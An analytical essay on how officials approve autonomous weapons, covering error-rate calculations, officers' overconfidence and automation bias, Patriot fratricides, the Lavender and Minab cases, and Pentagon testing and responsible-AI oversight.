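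The two cases are equally bad on average if 100 wrong attacks are exactly 100 times as bad as one. That seems unlikely in war, because a hundred attacks on friendly troops in one night could destroy a brigade or break an alliance. If harm grew with the square of the number of failures, for example, the expected harm would be about 2 for the independent munitions and 100 for the ones with the shared flaw.

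Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls the worst version of this "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side. Scharre illustrates a shared flaw with the F-22 fighter's first deployment to the Pacific. When eight of the aircraft crossed the international date line, the computers on all of them shut down because testers had not found out how the software would handle the change of date. The pilots nearly lost their aircraft.

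Scharre wants militaries to estimate a weapon's damage potential, meaning the harm it could do before a person can correct it. This depends on its armament and targets, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long a person takes to intervene. Scharre argues that when weapons have the same software, officials must add up the damage potential of all those operating at one time. A test of one munition cannot provide this total, because the total depends on how many the commander launches.

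The commander can do a lot to reduce this risk. Launching in small batches and checking the results of each limits the damage, and a cap on the number of attacks would do the same. Having a person approve each attack can also help, even if that person misses the first mistake, because someone may notice the problem after the second or third. Checking each batch and approving each attack take time, however, and small batches may fail against an enemy whose defences only a large salvo can overwhelm.

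### Harms without a common unit

The break-even rule requires someone to compare destroying an enemy vehicle with killing the people in a civilian one, and no agreed scale covers both. Schmitt and Schauss recount that when states negotiated Additional Protocol I in the 1970s, some delegates objected to the proportionality rule because it would require comparing "incommensurate values". Schmitt and Schauss concede that nobody can express the value of an attack's effect mathematically, and they do not want commanders to apply their formulas mechanically.

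Despite this serious limit, the method is worth keeping, because an official who approves a weapon makes the comparison anyway. Leaving aside any harm from not firing, approving the invented munition for the roads near the town, where it would hit 198 civilian vehicles and 95 military ones, makes sense only if hitting a civilian vehicle is less than half as bad as hitting a military one is good. Few officials would sign a statement saying so. Writing the ratio down lets colleagues see it and object, though it does not prove the ratio is right.

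The law of war judges proportionality attack by attack, so a commander cannot offset an excessive attack with other, proportionate ones. Adding up benefit and harm also obscures who receives each. Most of the expected benefit goes to the commander's own side, while the people harmed are often civilians who gain nothing from the attack.

Counting the danger of not firing can also justify attacks that look plainly wrong. If C is 15 times B, and H is still 4 times B, the threshold falls to 20 per cent, and a commander could approve attacks knowing that four in five would hit the wrong thing. The legal scholar Adil Haque would not allow this when the targets are people. In Schmitt and Schauss's summary, he agrees that an attacker should need less certainty as the danger of sparing a real target rises, but always at least a reasonable belief that the person is a combatant. His reason is that killing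 an innocent person is morally worse than failing to stop someone who may kill one.

Schmitt and Schauss prefer to weigh military value directly against humanitarian risk, because they think Haque brings non-legal ideas into the law. Haque's minimum seems wise for weapons that attack people or occupied vehicles, since an anxious commander can always imagine a larger C. It matters less for a gun that shoots at incoming rockets over an empty field, where a mistaken shot is unlikely to hurt anyone.

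### Whether any benefit is enough

Some critics reject the calculation altogether. In a 2018 paper excerpted by the Arms Control Association, the ICRC argued that concerns about the loss of human agency and dignity and the spreading of moral responsibility might rule out autonomous weapons that target people, and might even limit those that target equipment, depending on the danger to human life. Human Rights Watch reported that year that opponents had condemned fully autonomous weapons as "unconscionable". About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban, according to the Congressional Research Service, although some of their reasons concern safety and the law.

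On the strongest version of this view, a machine that selects a person to kill wrongs that person even if it never makes a mistake, because nobody has considered whether this particular person should die and the machine cannot understand what it is taking away. The argument also applies to weapons that already exist. Heller (2023) writes that forces in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and both sides in Ukraine, have used weapons with a fully autonomous mode.

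The usual reply is that refusing to use a weapon has victims too. In the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a paper for the UN expert group, the government described five ways in which these technologies could reduce harm to civilians:

- Munitions can destroy or disarm themselves if they do not reach a target.
- Software can search hours of video for civilians whom commanders would otherwise miss.
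- Better models can predict what a strike will damage.
- Weapons that find and follow their targets automatically can hit them more accurately, so forces can use fewer or smaller warheads.
- Robots and automatic defences can give troops under fire more time to think before they shoot back.

To illustrate the effect of accuracy, the paper uses the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam. American aircraft attacked it for seven years with hundreds of sorties and bombs before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Anyone living near such a bridge would be much safer with the guided bombs. The paper concludes that states should encourage such innovation and not stigmatise or ban it. Two years later, the United States government added in a statement, *Agenda item 5(e)* (2020), that taking the opportunities can be as important as minimising the risks.

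The examples are better evidence for the value of precision than for letting a machine choose the target. The crews who bombed the bridge had chosen it themselves, and software that searches video for civilians does not fire anything. The paper's closest examples of a machine choosing the target are the land-based version of Phalanx, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells, and a bomb whose submunitions pick out armoured vehicles by themselves. The paper does not compare how often autonomous weapons and people attack the wrong target. A state could ban weapons that choose human targets and still keep most of the listed benefits.

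The objection to letting a machine choose whom to kill still applies if an autonomous weapon makes fewer mistakes than humans do. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that studies military operations, wants the UN talks to focus on reducing unintended attacks instead of on the amount of human control. If the weapon does make fewer mistakes, opposing all delegation means accepting that human error will kill more civilians than the machine's errors would have. But judging by outcomes alone means allowing a machine to choose which people to kill, provided that its record is good enough. Better test data could show how often humans and machines make mistakes, but not whether it is wrong to let a machine make that choice.

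Refusing to authorise an autonomous weapon can also lead to soldiers' deaths. An essay in Small Wars Journal argues that commanders have a duty to send autonomous weapons instead of people on dangerous tasks whenever they can. Its example is breaking through a door in a city, where the first soldier in may meet a trap or a gunman. Commanders do have a duty to protect their soldiers, but a family may be behind that door, and the share of city homes with armed enemies inside can be very low.

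Using a machine should also change the threshold for firing. A soldier in the doorway may have to shoot quickly to survive, so the potential harm from not firing (C) is high. If a robot is there instead, waiting a few seconds may risk only the robot. Larry Lewis, whose work for CNA is described by Brookings, recommends letting machines wait or move closer until it is clear whether there is a threat. When nobody on the commander's own side is in danger, C is smaller, and the commander should demand a higher probability before the machine fires.

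## How well officers judge probabilities and machine advice

No published study appears to have tested whether the officials who approve autonomous weapons can do the statistics that the decision requires. Researchers could easily design a test that gives commanders a munition's test report and a description of an area, and asks what share of the munition's attacks there would hit real targets. The American senior review involves too few people at any one time for a statistical study, but researchers could recruit from the war colleges that educate future commanders, which take in new classes every year.

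The closest evidence comes from general tests of officers' judgment and from experiments where cadets or civilians take advice from a machine. Studies of doctors are also relevant, because a doctor interpreting a medical test has to make almost the same calculation as a commander reading a weapon's test report.

### How often officers are right when they feel sure

The largest test of officers' judgment is *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), in which the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries. They were studying at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College and similar schools in Canada and Norway, which officers normally attend around the time they become colonels. Each participant estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements about world affairs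 was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

The participants were badly overconfident. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true only about 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

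Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average over all answers of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, so the score punishes confident mistakes heavily. Someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68 per cent of them did worse than 0.25.

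They did know something about the subjects, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often. But their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge, and 96 per cent of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

This kind of error could change a decision to attack. By the break-even rule, an officer who is 90 per cent sure of a target can justify an attack even if a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a right one is good. If the true probability is 57 per cent, the attack is justified only if a wrong strike is no more than about 1.3 times as bad.

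The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that whatever statement they were reading was true. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and others for the chance that Islamic State had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent. Across 280 such pairs, the average total was 110 per cent, and 244 pairs totalled more than 100. An officer asked "is that a military vehicle?" may therefore give a higher chance that it is military than an officer asked "is that a civilian vehicle?" would. Staff could easily reduce this problem by asking both questions.

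These were quick surveys, and the participants had no staff, documents or stake in the answer. Tests with hard or misleading questions also make people look more overconfident, so the gap between 90 and 57 per cent is not a reliable correction for judgments about weapons. But the overconfidence appeared in all 19 classes, among both soldiers and civilians, and when participants used words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68 per cent of the time. The result is most worrying for decisions that officers make quickly and alone.

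Brief training improved participants' scores. Friedman had a random group spend about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier classes. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but it is still worse than answering 50 per cent every time. Friedman did not test the participants again to see whether the improvement lasted.

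Defence professionals can judge probabilities much better in their own jobs. Mandel and Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government intelligence analysts who covered the Middle East. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, and the remaining error came mainly from too little confidence, the opposite of what Friedman found. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* cites the Canadian result as evidence that analysts are relatively good at strategic forecasting.

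The Canadians probably did better partly because they were writing about a region they studied full-time, in reports for the government, and had time to think. Those conditions don't guarantee good calibration, though. Friedman describes two smaller studies of American intelligence judgments. In one, 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation were quite overconfident at first but improved over the years. In the other, 99 forecasts on a range of subjects were poorly calibrated on the whole.

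It is also hard to say which training produces good forecasters. According to *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018), intelligence agencies adopted many of their methods without systematic tests, because respected insiders recommended them. Mandel and Tetlock suspect that some of these methods make analysis worse.

The officials in the senior review have time, documents and experts, so they are more like the Canadian analysts, while a battery commander with ten minutes to decide whether to launch is more like Friedman's participants. However, the Canadian analysts were forecasting political events, and nobody has shown that people who forecast such events well can also interpret a weapon's false-alarm rate.

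### What doctors make of test results

A medical test flags patients much as a munition flags vehicles, and a doctor needs to know how many of the flagged patients are really ill. In 1978 Casscells and colleagues gave 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals a diagnosis problem of a kind that *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* describes as classic. In the problem, one person in 1,000 has a disease, and the test wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy people. The participants were asked for the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease.

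Among 1,000 people, the test will flag the one who is ill and about 50 who are healthy, so the answer is about 2 per cent. Only 11 of the 60 got it right, and the most common answer was 95 per cent. Manrai and colleagues repeated the question at a Boston hospital in 2014, 36 years later, and 14 of 61 people got it right, only a slightly higher share.

A recent German study suggests that the problem persists. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students of psychology or medicine. Depending on the problem, between 65 and 93 per cent of participants got it wrong. The researchers also asked participants how certain they were, and combined certainty and correctness into a score from −4 (certain and wrong) to +4 (certain and right). The physicians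 averaged −0.55 and the students −0.83, which was not a significant difference.

Experience seemed to help, though the groups were small. The 19 specialists and senior physicians averaged −0.15, and the 11 junior doctors averaged −1.24. Even in the senior group, 61 per cent got a breast cancer problem wrong.

The usual mistake is to confuse the chance that a test flags a sick person with the chance that a flagged person is sick. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* cites earlier research in which clinicians often made this mistake and got only about 10 per cent of answers right. A commander who confused a munition's detection rate with its positive predictive value would make the same mistake.

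The doctors' results are a reason to test officers, but they don't show how many officers would fail. Doctors should have an advantage, because medical schools teach these calculations and doctors see test results throughout their careers. Most officers have had less practice with false-alarm rates. But a doctor in a study has to answer alone, while an under secretary can ask a statistician. The commander's problem is also harder in that the exam question gives the share of people who are ill, whereas a commander has to estimate the share of vehicles that are military, and the enemy may be trying to distort that estimate.

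A numeracy test is a better guide to how well officers judge probabilities than their rank or education. *Predicting biases in very highly educated samples* found that, among highly educated people, those who were better with numbers made better judgments and were less overconfident. The link held after the study accounted for differences in education, age and gender. A colonel with a master's degree from a war college may therefore still be unable to interpret a false-alarm rate.

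The most useful lesson from medicine may be how to write the test report. Hefter and colleagues note that people judge probabilities much better from counts than from percentages, although many still make mistakes. A weapon's test report could therefore give the expected numbers of correct and mistaken attacks, with separate counts for a town and for the front.

### Following a machine's advice

An officer can misuse a machine by trusting it too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion). Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is better than one's own judgment.

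Too little trust in a machine can also kill people. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, was right to doubt his early-warning system when it reported an American missile attack. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, he knew the system was new and untested and did not pass the alert up the chain of command. A general habit of trust or suspicion will sometimes fail officers, so they need to know when to trust a system.

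The largest experiment on how people judge machine advice in a military setting, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz is the former official whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

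Reliance on the AI rose and then fell with people's knowledge of AI. Horowitz and Kahn measured this knowledge with a quiz and with questions about how much people had heard about AI and their experience of programming and AI products. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant changed an answer after advice from the AI.

| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
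| Having heard about AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Factual knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Practical experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little knowledge of AI overestimate how well they understand it, while people with more knowledge also know its limits. If so, a short introductory course could make officers rely on AI more without making them better at judging it. The evidence for this risk is indirect, because the experiment compared people who already differed in their knowledge and did not train anyone. Few participants had much background in AI, and only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly, so the estimates for the highest levels of knowledge are based on a small group.

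Some of the changes were correct, because the advice was sometimes right. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of correct changes rose with AI background, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent.

Participants who trusted AI more than average followed a system's advice more often when it was described as thoroughly tested than when it was described as still in testing. This description made less difference to participants who trusted AI less. A good test report may therefore have little influence on an officer who distrusts AI.

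Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey participants.

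These percentages seem to include trials in which the AI was right, so they understate how often wrong advice misled people. In a separate analysis, Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. They estimated error rates of about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. The cadets did clearly better, but wrong advice still misled them on a task they had the information to solve.

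The cadets also paid more attention to testing than the public did. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was thoroughly tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. The public's figures were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. The cadets' response is encouraging, because approving officials should respond to test evidence in the same way. But the cadets were told in a sentence that the system was well tested, and did not have to work out from a report whether that was true.

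Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The public respondents came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT had made many people familiar with AI's mistakes. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. The analysis adjusts for practice scores but cannot remove every difference between the groups.

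Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they count as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably misleading. The percentage is based on 516 trials, close to the 520 or so pieces of AI advice the cadets should have received in the easier rounds, so it probably includes cadets whose first answer already matched the AI's and who had no reason to switch. The advice was also designed to be right only about half the time, so participants who ignored it were not ignoring a reliable source.

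For autonomous weapons, the experiment's most important limitation is that it could only measure what people do when a machine gives them bad advice, not whether they notice a problem when the machine gives no warning. The operator of an automatic air-defence system needs to notice such problems, because the system may fire at a friendly aircraft without one. Reliable equipment can make them harder to notice, so a crew that has seen no mistakes for months may be the least prepared for the first one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

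The experiment also does not cover cases where every source agrees and all are wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes such a case from Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that enemy fighters were approaching an American platoon, and its snipers and machine-gun team then reported seeing them. Ramos, the platoon leader, authorised fire on the wrong location, and two American soldiers were wounded. The reports may not have been independent, since soldiers who expect an enemy are more likely to see one.

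Ramos concludes that people must still decide whether to kill in ground combat, because machines cannot interpret intentions and context. The example is fairly weak evidence for this, since an experienced officer with good information made the mistake. Ramos accepts that software might have helped by flagging contradictions, and that autonomous weapons may work over open sea or at high altitude.

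### Which weapons officers trust

Surveys of more senior officers have measured what they trust, but not whether that trust is justified. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, who now teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. Lushenko (2024) notes in *Trust but verify* that the group does not represent the whole military, although future generals and admirals come from such classes.

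Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war, and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied at random in nine ways, including the technology's precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians it killed. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) gives the full results, with the ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Autonomy reduced trust more when the system carried out strikes. Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect. Trust was 0.31 lower for systems that killed the most civilians than for those that killed no more than two.

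These are sensible priorities, and they contradict the idea that senior officers will accept any machine that helps them win. But the officers surveyed were given the number of civilians the technology had killed. Someone who approves a real weapon has to estimate that number in advance from the weapon's error rate and the likely traffic, and the survey did not test whether officers can do this.

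One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" for strike systems that have no human to hold accountable. This could mean either that the weapon finds 95 per cent of real targets or that 95 per cent of its attacks are on real targets. A weapon can meet the first standard but fall far short of the second, as the hypothetical munition did near the town.

Younger people may be less strict. In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 students in officer-training programmes at American universities. They trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate ones, especially if these contributed a lot to the mission. This is compatible with the West Point results, because Kahn and colleagues compared cadets with civilians rather than with senior officers.

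Distrust may not stop an officer from approving a technology. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) calls this a serious problem, but whether it is one depends on the reason for the distrust. An officer should refuse a weapon if its test report is weak, but approving it may be the better decision if the report is strong and the officer simply dislikes machines.

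### Lavender

Two disputed cases suggest how people use machine advice in war. In both, software helped choose the targets and people approved the strikes, so neither involved an autonomous weapon.

Lavender is an Israeli system that recommended people in Gaza as targets. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that staff often spent about 20 seconds on each before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. According to the magazine, the army approved wide use of the system after a check of several hundred names found that about 90 per cent were correct. Officers also said the army allowed an attack on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians, and on several occasions accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a senior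 commander.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. It also said it did not carry out strikes when the expected civilian harm was excessive.

Kahn and colleagues, relying on a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They write that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. But the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that, in general, someone who must approve a thousand recommendations in a day is rubber-stamping them. A thousand approvals in a 12-hour shift would leave 43 seconds for each, which supports the Center's argument but does not show that any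 Israeli officer had that workload.

A short review can still be careful if other analysts have already studied the target for days. The reported content of the review is more worrying than its length. Checking that a person is male doesn't show whether he is a militant, so it would catch only a small share of Lavender's mistakes.

If the 90 per cent figure is right, it is the list's positive predictive value, meaning that about one marked person in ten was not a militant. Under the break-even rule, attacking everyone on such a list makes sense only if killing a wrongly marked person is less than nine times as bad as killing a militant is good, even before counting the family and neighbours who die in the same strike. On this account, the officers knew the error rate and accepted it, so better statistical training would have changed the decision only if it also changed how they valued the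 people they might kill.

The figure would also apply only to the list that the army checked. If commanders later lowered the level of confidence needed to mark someone, the list would grow and probably contain a larger share of mistakes. The army would then have to check a new sample, as testers must re-evaluate a munition after its software changes.

Lavender is relevant to autonomous weapons because a commander who launches a searching munition also accepts an error rate for targets that nobody has examined one by one. However, Israeli staff had a chance to reject each name, whether or not they used it well, while someone who launches a munition without a data link cannot reject the targets it selects.

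### The school in Minab

The second case is a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. NDTV reported that the strike killed an estimated 120 children and that the Pentagon announced an investigation.

The cause has not been established. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. American forces were using Maven, a system that combines intelligence and helps staff identify targets. Palantir, the company that makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

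Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Each alleged cause would point to a different failure, though all three could be true at once. If the building was still listed as part of the base, an officer with excellent statistical judgment could have approved the strike, because the mistake was in the file. If someone warned that it was a school and others ignored the warning, the failure was in how the headquarters handled objections. To show automation bias, investigators would need evidence that officers accepted a recommendation from the software without checks that they could and should have made.

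Speed may have contributed. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one about every 86 seconds. Kahn and colleagues write that Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Each target may still have received more than 86 seconds of attention, since many teams can work at the same time and planners may have prepared some targets long before the war. The Pentagon could settle this by publishing who reviewed the school as a target, for how long, and with what information.

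Several targeting experts hope that more automation could prevent such mistakes. Software could compare each proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review, NDTV reports. This seems well worth doing, because public sources may not repeat the military database's errors. Before launching an autonomous munition, planners would have to make this comparison for the whole search area, since the munition might select a target that nobody had listed.

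## What technical knowledge approving officials have or can call on

The officers and doctors in these experiments mostly worked alone. An under secretary who approves a weapon has a staff, and even a battery commander can usually call someone for advice. It may not matter much, then, if neither can calculate a positive predictive value. Health ministers, for example, approve vaccines without being virologists. On this view, an approving official has to judge what a weapon is for and which risks are worth taking, and can leave the error rates to specialists.

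Approving officials have to rely on advisers for most of the technical work, since nobody could master a munition's sensors, its software, the law and the enemy's decoys. But an official who does not understand the subject will find it hard to know what to ask or to recognise good advice.

### Telling good advice from bad

Suppose two advisers disagree about whether the radar-hunting munition is safe enough to field, and the better adviser is right in 80 per cent of such disagreements. If q is the chance that the official believes the better adviser, the chance of a correct decision is

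0.8q + 0.2(1 − q)

An official who always picks the better adviser is right 80 per cent of the time. One who cannot tell the advisers apart has a q of 0.5 and is right half the time. An official who believes whoever sounds more certain will be right less than half the time if the weaker adviser usually sounds more certain.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), says a layperson can judge experts by their arguments, whether other experts agree, and their credentials, interests and track records. These are less useful for assessing advisers on autonomous weapons than for assessing surgeons, because there have been few past approvals and most of the results are secret. Agreement among advisers is also weak evidence if they all rely on the same test report.

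An adviser's interests are easier to check. In a hypothetical case, half the weapons submitted for approval are good enough to field. The engineers who built them recommend 95 per cent of the good ones but also 80 per cent of the bad ones, because their programme depends on approval. Their recommendation raises the chance that a weapon is good from 50 to only 54 per cent. If independent testers recommend 90 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones, their recommendation raises it to 82 per cent. An official can look for a bias towards approval without statistics, by asking when an adviser last recommended a refusal.

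A simple question can also expose a gap in the advice. In 1991, the Army warned Patriot users about running the system for very long periods. A commander could have asked how many hours was too long, and would have either got a number or learned that nobody had one.

### What Patriot crews and commanders knew in 2003

Operational tests before the 2003 war had shown that the Patriot system misclassified some of the objects it tracked, according to John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades at the US Army Research Laboratory. This knowledge might have helped prevent the system's shootdowns of friendly aircraft that year, but the developers and the people who trained the crews did too little about the problem.

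The battery that destroyed the British Tornado was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Royal Air Force's inquiry, the system classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the crew. They had about a minute to decide. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

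The inquiry considered the crew fully trained, but their training had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms, and had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew also had a poor picture of the airspace because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

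The loss of the US Navy F/A-18 ten days later involved a misunderstanding about the controls. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the launchers were on standby, which kept them from firing. When a false ballistic missile appeared on the display, a headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready" as preparation, but the system was still in automatic mode and fired at once. Someone giving that order needs to know what "ready" does in automatic mode, which doesn't take an engineering degree.

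The Defense Science Board concluded that training Patriot crews to trust the software was poorly suited to the war they were fighting. It also blamed weak links between Patriot and other radars and the unreliable equipment used to identify friendly aircraft, neither of which more training would have fixed.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley criticises crew training more harshly. Crews practised mostly through routine drills, which teach the right sequence of actions but not when to doubt the display, and the Army gave them too little time to become experts. Hawley argues that a supervised weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

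Better training might still not have saved the Tornado, since a minute is very little time to overrule a computer that reports an incoming missile. The people who had chosen the classification criteria, operating mode and training months earlier had more time. They needed to know what Patriot misclassifies as a missile and how many friendly aircraft would fly past it. Testers knew something about the misclassifications, and air planners knew something about the air traffic. Nothing in the published findings suggests that anyone with authority over the batteries considered both.

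### What the rules require people to know

The public text of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 sets no technical qualification for the three officials in the senior review, but it does require training for operators and commanders. The services must certify that operators have been trained in what a system can do and how to use it. Training must also teach commanders and operators the system's limits in realistic conditions, including enemy interference.

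Federal law requires the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who takes part in approval before development, to have an extensive background in technology, science or engineering. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who takes part in approval before fielding, needs a background in system development, engineering, production or management, so a management background is enough. The law doesn't require the Under Secretary for Policy or the Vice Chairman to have a technical background.

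All three officials who examine the finished weapon could therefore lack technical training, even though their review has the most test data to read. This may be less serious if they have managed complex programmes, because they will have seen plenty of test reports. But the department has no check on the officials who approve the weapon equivalent to the certification it gives operators.

### Testers, lawyers and engineers

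The most independent adviser is probably the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983. The director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress and approves the test plans of major programmes. Before such a programme enters full production, the director must report whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works in realistic conditions. The services' test agencies run most of the tests.

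In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive) and ended its contractor support. He said much of its work was redundant and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

The services still run trials, but the cut weakened the check on them. If the office has to cover as many programmes as before, each person has about twice as much to examine and may have no time to ask whether a service tested a munition in a busy port as well as a desert. An under secretary who reads the final report might never learn that the office had not checked this.

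In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) made 13 recommendations for improving the Pentagon's test policies, partly so that troops could get weapons faster, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Programmes can usually fix faults with less delay if they find them before production begins.

Lawyers can advise whether a weapon with a given error rate would be lawful in its planned use, but they get the error rate from the testers, so the legal review does not independently check that rate. The engineers who built the weapon know it best, but they have the most to lose if officials refuse to approve it.

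Officials can also consult the chief digital and AI officer, a post created in 2021. The officer advises the Secretary on AI and is responsible for speeding up its adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. These duties can conflict. The office now belongs to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A specialist with doubts about a weapon may therefore have to raise them with a superior whose job is to get new technology built.

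### What the Government Accountability Office found

The chief digital and AI officer's Responsible AI Division helps programmes apply the Pentagon's principles for AI. A GAO review published on 14 October found that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others while the office was being reorganised. As of April, the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan for responsible AI.

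The GAO survey that found some officials unsure about monitoring covered one AI project in each of ten parts of the department, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. Officials on six of the ten projects said their teams had identified risks in using the AI in an operational environment, KJZZ reports. Looking for risks is part of the job, so finding them isn't necessarily a bad sign. The other four teams may have had safer projects or may have looked less carefully, and an approving official should want to know which.

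Officials on four projects said their requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that these tenets come from a memo, not a binding instruction. Most of the projects had taken at least first steps to follow them.

The department also has a council where people working on responsible AI can compare problems. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department said they had run into difficulties during the gap that more collaboration could have eased. GAO warned that without a charter the council was "at risk of lapsing again". The department agreed to write a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but it had done neither by 22 October.

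The survey covered only ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, so it can't show how well advised the officials in the senior review are. It does show that programme staff looking for help with responsible AI would have found very few people to ask. Officials in six of the ten components said that sharing tools and lessons would help them, so components could have given each other some of the missing advice for free.

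In a January speech, Hegseth said that the risks of going too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Three Democratic senators took the opposite view in a September letter, complaining that agencies had put faster adoption ahead of effective governance. It is hard to weigh the risks of delay against those of imperfect alignment without knowing how imperfect a system is, and testers and the Responsible AI Division are there to find that out.

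### Teaching senior officers about AI

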